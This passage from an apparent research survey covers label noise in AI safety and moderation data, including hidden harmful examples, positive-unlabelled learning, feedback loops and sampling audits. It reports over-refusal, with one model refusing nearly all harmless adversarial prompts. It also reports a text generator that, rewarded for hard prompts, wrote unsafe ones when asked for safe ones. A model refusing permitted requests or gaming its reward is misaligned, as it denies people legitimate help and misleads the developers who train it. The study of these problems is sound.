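Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found something similar in PKU-SafeRLHF, where a GPT-4o-mini judge rated 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. They call the safety labels "effectively inverted", which overstates the problem, because the chosen answer is still meant to be the safer of the two. With DPO, a pair of harmful answers teaches the model to prefer the milder one but never shows it a refusal. The danger is greater when a developer uses the chosen answers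 for supervised fine-tuning. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a common procedure that does this before DPO, so their models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, including the harmful ones.

All three audits cover data that people had labelled or compared for safety. The errors come from poor judgements or misread comparisons. None of the audits measures how many harmful requests are hidden in general instruction data, where refusal training comes closest to the Big-Vul pattern.

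### How few harmful answers weaken refusals?

According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), early fine-tuning studies found that a small amount of harmful data can substantially weaken a model's safety training. Later studies found that covertly harmful data and seemingly benign data also pose risks. Researchers now design defences against very small amounts of harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, tests its method by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on only ten harmful examples.

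Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken refusals. The study of internal probes described above imitated a provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's benign data, usually 1,600 examples. In 84 of 138 runs, the model's compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. A few hidden harmful answers could have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain so many runs. A developer who sees refusals weaken after fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that the data contained harmful answers. Comparing the result with fine-tuning on the same amount of carefully checked data would help to separate the two causes.

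These experiments start with a model that already refuses and then train it without further refusals. In a refusal training set, ten harmful answers would be mixed with thousands of refusals, which should reduce the effect of the harmful answers. Bhalla and colleagues offer some evidence that diluted examples can still affect a model. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in Dolci's fine-tuning data to show an added trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and added matching preferences for 5% of the prompts used in DPO. The model learned every trait they tried.

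But 5% is far more than ten examples in 5,000 (0.2%). The rest of the data also did not specifically teach the model to avoid goblins, whereas refusals teach it to avoid harmful answers. It is still unclear how many harmful answers an ordinary mix of refusals and general data can counteract.

### Needless refusals

A developer could reduce the risk of hidden positives by marking every doubtful request as harmful. The model would then learn to refuse some requests it should answer.

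Needless refusals can arise even when every label is right. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and that a model can learn to refuse when that wording appears elsewhere. For example, in the safety data described in *How I Aligned Your Model*, short requests beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain" were almost always paired with refusals, so the developers added harmless requests with the same form.

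The link can also involve groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues audited a dataset in which the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the part meant to teach harmlessness than in the part meant to teach helpfulness. They found that training on it can cause needless refusals that differ between demographic groups.

The usual test for needless refusals is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts (*Tulu 3*, 2024). A safe prompt might ask how to "kill a process" on a computer, an example from *CourtGuard* (2026). The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything would do perfectly on the safe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a newer test, XSB, which has 580 prompts and a companion version with longer conversations.

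Results from *Olmo 3* (2025) show that testing a model only on harmful requests, or only on harmless ones, can be misleading. On a set of adversarial prompts, one model in the comparison refused 99.6% of the harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Four other entries answered at least 99% of the harmless requests but refused fewer than 18% of the harmful ones.

Refusal rates also depend on how the tester detects a refusal. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applied two methods to one model's answers to the unsafe XSTest prompts. Searching for phrases that typically open a refusal gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while the WildGuard classifier gave 97.5%. Changing how a model phrases its refusals could therefore change its measured refusal rate, even if it refuses just as often.

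### PU learning for reward models

Researchers have applied positive-unlabelled learning to reward models, which score answers or actions so that another model can learn to earn high scores. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) did this outside language models, using demonstrations as known successes and other recorded behaviour as the unlabelled pool, and simply set the share of successes to 50%. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the method to small language models.

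*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to refusal training. It considers feedback such as a user copying an answer. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but many satisfied users copy nothing. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, uses one model to estimate whether an answer is good and another to estimate whether the user would have reacted to a good one. It uses both estimates to decide how far each answer without feedback should count as good or bad.

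They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the severity of harm as the true label, and hid some of the labels to simulate missing feedback. They then used some of the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain. The last two columns give the share of the chat model's answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe.

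| Training of the reward model | R² | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without feedback as negatives | 0.55 | 83.8% | 76.5% |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| LaGAM, a newer PU method | 0.75 | 90.6% | 83.7% |
| ImplicitRM | 0.79 | 92.6% | 88.3% |

Most of the positive-unlabeled (PU) methods did better than treating missing feedback as a negative, though one did slightly worse. The difference was largest when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² between ImplicitRM and treating missing feedback as a negative was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers had feedback, and 0.10 when 90% did.

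The simulation favoured PU learning because Wang and colleagues hid the labels of good answers at random, which satisfies SCAR. ImplicitRM is designed for cases where users react to some kinds of answer more than others. Wang and colleagues also did not measure needless refusals. They gave their judge only harmful requests, and it counted any refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

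This test also differs from refusal training in its hidden positives, which are safe answers that got no feedback. Treating them as negatives teaches the reward model to undervalue safe behaviour. In a refusal training set, the hidden positives are harmful requests among the general prompts.

No published study appears to have tested PU learning on a refusal training set, with the marked requests as positives and the general prompts as the unlabelled pool. The SCAR assumption would be hard to defend in that setting, because many marked requests come from collections written or selected to test safety, and a harmful request made by an ordinary user in a general conversation may look quite different. A classifier could learn to tell the collections apart by their style, as happened with archives of vulnerable code, and still miss the unmarked harmful requests.

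## How does harmful content differ from vulnerable code as a labelling problem?

Treating unflagged examples as negatives is less risky for harmful content than for code in some ways and riskier in others. Content is much quicker to check, so dataset builders can more easily avoid labelling posts as negative without reading them, and some apparent hidden positives reflect disputes about a policy. But people who post harmful content may try to avoid detection, and a deployed classifier often determines which posts moderators read. Both make it less random which harmful posts go unflagged.

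| | Vulnerable code | Harmful content | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a "safe" label | Often hours of work, and a failed attack proves little | Usually one reading | Weaker |
| What makes an item positive | Mostly how the program behaves | A written policy, which can change | Mixed |
| Attempts to hide | Rare, since most flaws are mistakes | Common among some users | Stronger |
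| Who chooses what to examine | Mostly researchers and developers | Often the classifier's scores | Stronger |
| Evidence outside the item | Elsewhere in the program | In other messages, which may be gone | About the same |

### How quickly can someone check a label?

A moderator can usually decide within seconds whether a comment is a threat, but testing a function takes far longer. Zhang and Chen cite documentation from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, which says that preparing a test for one piece of code typically takes several hours and requires knowledge of the project. In many projects the tests run only about 30% of the code, so they cannot reveal a flaw in the rest.

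A builder who worries about hidden positives in a set of comments can therefore have people or a model read the negatives, though a quick reading is not always reliable. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rated 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments collection. It rated 22.3% of them toxic, including 65% of those labelled toxic by humans and 19% of the rest. These rates imply that humans labelled only about 7.6% toxic, so counting toxic comments with Haiku would give about three times the human figure.

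Haiku was not necessarily wrong each time it disagreed with the original labels, because people who re-read part of Civil Comments for an earlier audit also rejected many of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 between Haiku and the human labels and 0.55 between the two human audits of Big-Vul. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but labels made by reading posts are not necessarily more consistent than labels made by studying code.

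### Labels that depend on a policy

Whether a given program can divide by zero is a fact about the program, but a comment counts as harassment only under a rule that someone wrote and may later change.

Suppose the forum in the running example bans a kind of comment that it used to allow, and 200 of its 10,000 comments are of that kind. Moderators had left them all online because they broke no rule. Positives rise from 500 to 700, while flags stay at 100. The label frequency falls from 20% to 14%, and the hidden-positive rate rises from 4% to 6%, although moderators have made no new mistakes.

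Those 200 labels are wrong for a classifier that has to enforce the new rule, but the builder knows what changed and can look for the affected comments. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of past cases. After a policy change, moderators retrieve the affected cases and update their labels. *CoPE* (2025) trains a labelling model on examples from contradictory policies, so that it learns to apply whichever policy it is given. An organisation can then change its policy without retraining the model.

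Whether something counts as a vulnerability also depends partly on policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". According to the rules, decisions about insecure default settings may attract more disputes than others. But changes to the rules do not apply retroactively to published CVE records, whereas a platform may well want to apply a new policy to old posts.

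### Hidden positives that are really disputes

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) measured how much the definition of a harm affects its labels. GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations from the HarmBench safety test under six definitions of each category. For non-violent crime, the labels from two definitions differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. For hate speech the figure was only 3 to 20, but HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so most of the conversations were probably easy to rule out.

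People also disagreed when they had the same definition. Three annotators with a detailed definition of non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models given the same document. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the written test, so some of the human disagreement came from mistakes in following the definition.

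*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between annotators: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. For example, a ban on "offensive language" is ambiguous about whether a teacher may quote it. Better training can reduce mistakes and a clearer policy can remove ambiguity, but neither settles a difference in values. A majority vote doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

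Disputes can be more common among "benign" labels than "harmful" ones. Reviewers of the synthetic safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* endorsed 91.0% of the "harmful" labels but only 65.3% of the "benign" ones. The rest include labels they were unsure about or gave no answer on. Some reviewers thought that a fictional or softened scenario still had a harmful purpose. An audit that counted every "benign" label that reviewers didn't endorse as a hidden positive would therefore overcount clear errors.

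Labellers can also disagree most where mistakes matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health safety testing, experts disagreed most about content on suicide and self-harm.

None of this justifies treating unread comments as safe. If nobody read a comment, its label doesn't reflect anyone's opinion, so it isn't evidence for either side of a dispute.

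People also disagree about which flaws in code deserve a flag. In interviews for *How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), most maintainers said they had little or no understanding of how CVE entries get published. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 GitHub security advisories that had no CVE number and found no valid reason for the omission in 172. Big-Vul would miss these flaws even though somebody had described them.

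### People who try to avoid detection

Most programmers who create a vulnerability do so by accident. The CVE Program excludes general-purpose malicious code from its definition of a vulnerability. Croft and colleagues attribute the shortage of good vulnerability data to the rarity of vulnerabilities, inconsistent reporting and organisations' unwillingness to publish sensitive data. An organisation that keeps a flaw secret withholds the report without disguising the code.

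Some people who post harmful content try to disguise it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,612 chat messages from 94 users of the gaming platform, which is popular with children. The platform had already filtered messages from all of these users, and they kept changing how they wrote as they learned what the filter caught. Because the sample included only users with filtered messages, the result does not show how common this behaviour is across the platform.

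When people deliberately avoid detection, the chance of a flag depends on how well they hide the harm, which breaks the SCAR assumption. The flagged examples over-represent people who did not try to hide it or failed. They also become dated as users abandon wording that the filter recognises. An accidental flaw such as a buffer overflow does not change in response to a detector, so malware is a closer parallel to harmful content here.

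### When the classifier decides what people review

Moderators can read only a tiny share of what people post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms often remove posts that a classifier scores above one threshold, leave up those below a second, lower threshold, and send the rest to reviewers. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the classifier.

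Researchers call this kind of gap the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. The same gap affects testing because the test data come from the decision system that people want to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

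When a defendant stays in jail, the data doesn't show what would have happened on release. Someone who trains on unflagged examples as negatives also has missing labels, but fills in each one as "safe".

This can get worse over two rounds. Suppose, for example, that the forum receives 10,000 new comments in each round and its classifier can distinguish three groups.

| Group | Comments | Truly harmful |
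|---|---|---|
| Resemble threats | 250 | 200 |
| Resemble coded abuse | 600 | 300 |
| Everything else | 9,150 | 0 |

The original classifier was trained on a carefully read sample, so it correctly scores the groups at 80%, 50% and 0%. Moderators can read 400 comments per round. They start with the highest scores, ignore anything below 20%, and correctly judge every comment they read. Every comment they do not remove gets the label "safe".

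In the first round, they read all 250 comments that resemble threats and remove 200. They use their remaining 150 readings on comments that resemble coded abuse and remove 75. The other 225 cases of coded abuse enter the training data labelled "safe". The new labels mark only 75 of the 600 comments in that group as harmful, so the retrained classifier scores the group at 12.5%.

The group's score is below the 20% cut-off, so in round two moderators read no comments from the group, and all 300 new cases of coded abuse get the label "safe". Retraining on both rounds lowers the score to about 6%, and retraining on round two alone lowers it to zero.

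| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Score for comments that resemble coded abuse | 50% | 12.5% |
| Comments reviewed | 400 | 250 |
| Harmful comments removed | 275 | 200 |
| Hidden positives added | 225 | 300 |
| Measured precision | 69% | 80% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 55% | 40% |

The measured results improve while the system gets worse. Measured recall is perfect because moderators removed only comments the classifier had sent them. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows a related effect in a simulation, where adding human-labelled and model-labelled examples in each round increased both accuracy and bias.

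In the forum example, the damage comes from the labels on unread comments. If the builder had trained only on the 400 comments that moderators read, the score for the group resembling coded abuse would have stayed at 50%, because half of the 150 comments they read from that group were harmful. This works only because those 150 were typical of the group.

Leaving out unreviewed items can still fail badly when the reviewed ones are unusual. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases the model accepted can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed range permits. In their example, the model accepts only one type of case, 10% of the population, and so never receives labels for the other 90%. Giving more weight to rare examples can't help with a type of case that never appears in the labelled data,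 a limit that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also describes.

Even small differences can grow in such a loop. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police officer who patrols two areas in proportion to their recorded crimes and records only crimes found on patrol. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second area.

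Reports from residents weaken this effect because they do not depend on where the officer goes. By the formula in the paper, the first area should get about 48% of the patrols. It gets 38% if residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46% if they carry half.

User reports could do the same for moderation, because a user can report a comment that the classifier scored at zero. Reports help less with abuse that most users do not recognise. Platforms can also select posts for review for other reasons. In *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, the number of views and type of content help determine what people check.

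*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) states that there is no feedback loop through the training data if examples enter it independently of the model's decisions. A small independent check may still leave most misses undetected. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), an experiment on credit checks, analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. If 20 of the cleared cases were misses, the analysts would find about one.

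Big-Vul has little of this problem because its flags come from public vulnerability reports, and detectors trained on it did not influence which functions researchers examined. Datasets built from flaws that AI models find, as at Mozilla, could have more of it if developers use earlier results to decide which code the model examines next.

### Harm across messages and flaws across functions

In both fields, the evidence for a label may lie outside the labelled item. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, asked a language model whether 138 vulnerable functions could be recognised from their own code. The model judged that 99 of them (72%) required evidence from elsewhere. In 60% of those cases the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls, and in 19% it was in a caller's checks. Risse and colleagues found that every vulnerable function they studied required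 such outside evidence. The 72% figure may be lower partly because the model had a summary of each flaw.

A flaw can also involve several functions. Risse and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of vulnerabilities showed up in one function but were repaired in another. A dataset that labels only repaired functions as vulnerable may include the other function as a negative.

Harm can also be spread across several messages in a conversation. Kaushik and colleagues divided about two million Roblox messages into 38,856 blocks of roughly 50 messages. A language model marked 7,254 blocks, or 19%, as unsafe, although the messages had already passed through the platform's filter. The researchers checked examples by hand rather than every block, so 19% is not a measured rate of harm. They concluded that the filter caught isolated explicit terms but often missed harm that developed over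 a conversation.

A conversation can be an attempt to exploit a child even if every message in it would be labelled "safe" when read alone, so reviewing more messages one at a time would not find it. Berlin and Swanda therefore label whole conversations, with one label for harmful intent and another for harmful content, so that a harmful request still counts if the chatbot refuses it.

An auditor of open-source code can usually retrieve the rest of the program, but someone labelling a message may not have access to the rest of the conversation. Roblox messages disappear from the screen after a while, and many comment datasets leave out the surrounding discussion.

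### Should the lesson from code carry over?

The best argument against treating harmful content like vulnerable code is that content moderators have a practical alternative to assuming unflagged examples are harmless. They can read those examples, as the builders of many chatbot safeguards already do, and they can reduce disagreement about the labels. For the case library in *Case as Judge*, 20 senior moderators labelled examples in five rounds. Two people independently checked a random 10% of the labels in each round, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. Berlin and Swanda used detailed definitions to reduce disagreement between leading language models to under 3 per 1,000 real conversations. A dataset made this carefully has little in common with Big-Vul's negatives, which are functions that a security fix left unchanged.

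High agreement is less reassuring when harm is rare. If 4% of the examples are harmful, a moderator who calls everything safe will agree with a perfect one 96% of the time. Language models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. A second reading aimed at the rare cases could still find these errors, with far less work than testing thousands of functions.

A classifier trained on flags learns the chance that an item will be flagged, whether the item is a function or a comment. On a platform, that chance depends on what moderators had time to read, what the previous classifier sent them and how well the poster avoided attention. Reddit moderators had removed only about 5% to 11% of the violations that researchers estimated, while roughly 20% of known Firefox vulnerabilities had a flag. Using unread posts as negatives is therefore probably a bigger problem than using unflagged code,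 even after allowing for disputed cases. The problem is much smaller for content that people have read under a clear policy.

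## How should unflagged data be checked and used?

A builder should start by having people read a random sample of the unflagged pool. Reading a few hundred examples shows whether hidden positives are common enough to matter and which kinds of harm the flags miss. Rare but severe harms need a different kind of sample. The best remedy depends on how much work the reading takes and which mistakes the classifier's users can tolerate.

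### Reading a random sample

1. Remove duplicates from the unflagged pool and draw 500 items at random.
2. Have people read them under a written policy, with the surrounding conversation and without the classifier's scores.
3. Record which items are harmful and what kind of harm each contains.
4. Compare those kinds with the kinds among the flagged items.

If 30 of the 500 are harmful, the estimated hidden-positive rate h is 6%. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/500), or about 1.1 points, so the 95% range is about 4% to 8%.

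An audit that finds no harmful items still gives an upper limit on h, the harmful share of the pool. If 1% of the pool were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless items in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore puts h below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses 97.5% confidence for its upper bound, which would raise the limit here to about 1.2%.

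The fourth step tests whether flags are spread evenly. On the forum from the earlier examples, 500 unflagged comments would include about 20 harmful ones, about 15 of them coded abuse, compared with only six of the 106 removed comments. A builder who saw this difference would know not to use a method that assumes SCAR.

The same calculation works for code, but a reviewer can easily miss a flaw in a function, so the result is closer to a minimum estimate.

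### Sampling for rare harms

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated how many randomly chosen items people must read to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value. This takes about 1,500 items when the rate is 5.9%, about 9,500 when it is 1%, and about 96,000 when it is 0.1%.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. A classifier sorts the pool into groups by score, people read a random sample from each group, and the builder weights each group's rate by its size:

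h = Σ (N_g/N) × h_g,

where N_g is the number of items in group g, N is the size of the pool and h_g is the rate found in that group. A poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people supply all the labels.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 unflagged posts contain a severe threat. A classifier puts 2,000 posts with 80 of the threats in a high-scoring group, and the other 98,000 posts with 20 threats in a low-scoring group. People read 500 posts from each. They will find about 20 threats in the high-scoring group and probably none in the low-scoring group. Because they read a quarter of the high-scoring group, those 20 threats represent about 80. The raw rate, 20 in 1,000, is 20 times the true rate, so each group's count must be scaled up to the group's full size before the counts are combined.

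Readers will probably find no threats in the low-scoring group. They have about a 10% chance of finding one, which would count as 196 threats in the estimate. Most such audits would therefore estimate about 80 threats, and most of the rest about 276. The estimates are correct on average, with a standard error of about 65 threats, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of the same size. But finding no threats in a sample of 500 from the low-scoring group is still consistent with nearly 600 threats there. The classifier can direct readers to the harm it detects, but a low score doesn't rule out harm. In this example, the estimate would be most precise if about 780 of the 1,000 readings came from the low-scoring group.

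Wei and colleagues tried stratified sampling on six Reddit communities, reading 400 visible comments from each. They estimated that personal attacks made up 7.0% of the comments in r/politics and 1.5% in r/legaladvice. Stratifying reduced the number of readings needed by 15% to 42%. However, their confidence intervals look too narrow. They give 6.4% to 7.6% for r/politics, but their sample-size calculation implies roughly 5% to 9% for 400 comments.

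Pinterest has used a related method every day for over a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that every item has at least a small chance of selection, which rises with its views and risk score, and that the estimate corrects for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

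Putting too much weight on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, a moderate weight made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. A very heavy weight made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate weight did, because a few unlikely selections dominated the estimate. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, so someone auditing a training set would leave views out of the weights.

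### When a model does the reading

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%. Dobi and colleagues warn that false alarms dominate when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items are violations and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the items it marks are harmless.

A builder can correct for known error rates. If the judge marks a share m of the pool, finds a share r of the harmful items and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones, then

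h = (m − f)/(r − f).

A judge that marks 90% of harmful items (r) and 3% of harmless ones (f) would mark 8.2% of a pool in which 6% of items are harmful. Applying the formula to the 8.2% recovers the true rate of 6%.

The correction fails if the builder measures r on harmful items unlike those in the unflagged pool. Suppose a judge on the forum recognises 95% of threats but only 5% of coded abuse, and never marks a harmless comment. Nearly all the removed comments are threats, so measuring r on them gives 90%. The unflagged pool contains 100 threats and 294 cases of coded abuse, and the judge marks about 110 of these 394 comments. The corrected estimate of h is therefore 1.2%, but the true rate is 4.0%. A classifier trained on the removals would miss mostly the same comments as the judge, so their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm the estimate.

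Adding more judges may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on a task where each item asks whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and none of the tasks concerned harm, so these rates may not carry over to moderation.

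*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Some labelling procedures do not catch shared errors. In *CHILLGuard* (2026), for example, four models vote and a fifth only breaks ties, so the fifth never reviews a mistake that all four make.

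People therefore need to read a random selection of the items the judge passed. Pinterest sends a random subset of each sample to human reviewers for this reason.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by people | A clear policy and time to read | Large pools, and harm that readers don't recognise |
| Relabelling by a language model | A judge that people have tested on unflagged items | Blind spots the judge shares with the classifier |
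| Dropping high-scoring unflagged items | A classifier that already ranks items well | Harmless items that look harmful, and harm with low scores |
| Active learning | Repeated rounds of human reading | Harm that the current classifier confidently passes |
| Writing benign examples on purpose | Good starting examples and a check of the results | Mislabelled output, and text unlike real use |
| Semi-supervised training | Some reliable labels for both classes | Confident wrong guesses about unlabelled items |
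| PU losses | The class prior and a model of how flags arise | Kinds of harm that rarely get flagged |
| Lower weights on doubtful negatives | An estimate of how doubtful each label is | Hidden positives that don't look doubtful |

### What model-based relabelling changes

Relabelling often corrects more false flags than hidden positives. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), of the company FutureAGI, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck public and private safety datasets, and reviewed samples of its changes by hand. The model changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels. It moved 9,738 items from unsafe to safe and only 341 the other way, under 2% of the text labelled safe. For images, it disagreed with at least 12% of the "safe" labels. Because text and images differed this much, a builder should audit each source separately.

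The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of this moderation model relabeled 1.19 million examples without an outside judge. They split the examples into halves and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. They then used each pair of models to relabel the other half, and marked an item "controversial" when the two disagreed.

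The "controversial" label separates some disputes about policy from plain errors. On prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 81.3% when controversial items counted as safe and 68.8% when they counted as unsafe. On the first Aegis dataset, the figures were 76.0% and 91.4%. But splitting the data can't reveal a kind of harm that is labeled "safe" in both halves, because every model would learn the same mistake.

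For code, *CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to score 43,029 function changes from security commits by how likely each was to fix a vulnerability, and also filtered out changes to tests. In a manual check of 487 changes, 28.7% were real vulnerability fixes. Keeping only changes that scored at least 3 out of 4 raised the share to 90.6% but left 8,203 functions.

These figures imply that the filter also discarded about 4,900 real fixes, or 14% of everything it removed. Reusing the discarded functions as negatives would therefore add hidden positives. CleanVul instead pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so the filter cleans the positive class and does not examine untouched functions.

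Smaller models can do more damage when they check negatives. *ARHN* (2026) studies document search, where a negative is a passage assumed not to answer a query. A model with 8 billion parameters relabelled 3.1 negatives per query as positive and removed another 3.9, while a 32-billion-parameter model relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller model's mistakes, which include removing informative negatives. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) limits the cost of checking by having a cheaper model pick out suspect negatives and a stronger one recheck them, but the stronger model doesn't check any that the cheaper one missed.

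### Dropping or down-weighting doubtful items

Dropping suspicious negatives takes less work than reading them, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose a classifier can't tell apart 1,300 comments that mention killing. Moderators removed 300 of them as threats. The 1,000 left online include 200 more threats and 800 harmless remarks about video games. If all 1,000 are dropped, the only such comments left in the training data are threats, so the classifier learns to flag the harmless remarks too.

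| Treatment of the 1,000 unflagged comments | Score the classifier learns |
|---|---|
| Correct labels for all of them | 38% |
| Keep all as negatives | 23% |
| Keep all as negatives, at 48% weight | 38% |
| Keep all as negatives, at 10% weight | 75% |
| Drop all of them | 100% |

With a threshold of 50%, dropping the unflagged comments would make the classifier mark all the harmless remarks about games as threats. Giving the unflagged comments a lower weight can produce exactly the right score, but choosing 48% instead of 10% requires knowing how many of the comments are threats. Reading a random sample of the comments would provide an estimate.

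Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, tested a version of this remedy at Apple. They dropped training examples that the model still fitted badly after training, whatever their label. F1 rose on all four test sets, and on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, it rose from 0.49 to 0.59. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, fell slightly on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Some of the F1 gain may therefore have come from a shift in the model's scores rather than from better ranking of the examples.

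A related method, confident learning, works only if a model trained on the noisy labels is already accurate enough to detect the errors, as *Adjudicator* (2025) points out. Coded abuse that the model scores near zero would stay in the training set at full weight.

### Choosing what to read and what to write

At OpenAI, active learning found far more harmful examples than random sampling did. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google method in which a language model labels a large pool, clustering finds places where its positive and negative labels overlap, and experts judge only those examples. According to the post, this can reduce the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000. Experts should still judge some randomly chosen examples, to catch harm that the model confidently labels as harmless.

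Dataset builders can replace the hard negatives they drop with newly written benign examples. Qwen3Guard's developers paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the model would not treat the word "make" as a sign that a prompt is unsafe.

Generated examples need checking too. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a text generator for producing prompts that were difficult for their classifier. The generator began to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. One of its "safe" prompts was a request for a way to manipulate people. After two rounds of this training, the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.47, down from 0.69 before it was trained on any of the generator's examples.

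### Semi-supervised safety classifiers

Semi-supervised training, unlike PU learning, starts with a small set of reliable labels for both classes. The model then predicts labels for the remaining examples. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tested several such methods on WildGuard's training data with a 180-million-parameter model.

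In the simplest method, the model predicts a label for an unlabelled prompt and, if its confidence is high enough, is trained to give the same label to a reworded version. MultiMatch, which did best on WildGuard prompts, compares predictions from three output layers and checks whether they have been stable during training. Dinută and colleagues used language models to reword each text while preserving any harmful intent. The table gives F1 on the harmful class.

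| Labelled examples | Training | WildGuard prompts | Aegis 2.0 prompts | OpenAI moderation prompts | WildGuard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Labels only | 0.748 | 0.642 | 0.531 | 0.586 |
| 200 | MultiMatch | 0.795 | 0.672 | 0.589 | 0.607 |
| 2,000 | Labels only | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.659 | 0.689 |
| 2,000 | MultiMatch | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.585 | 0.704 |
| All (77,013 prompts or 34,038 answers) | Labels only | 0.870 | – | – | 0.721 |

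With 2,000 labels, MultiMatch came within about two points of training on the full set. Ordinary training on the same 2,000 labels came within about four, so most of the reduction in labels needed came from having good labels rather than from the unlabelled data. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, MultiMatch with 2,000 labels did much worse than ordinary training. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the small model and the narrow source of unlabelled data may explain this.

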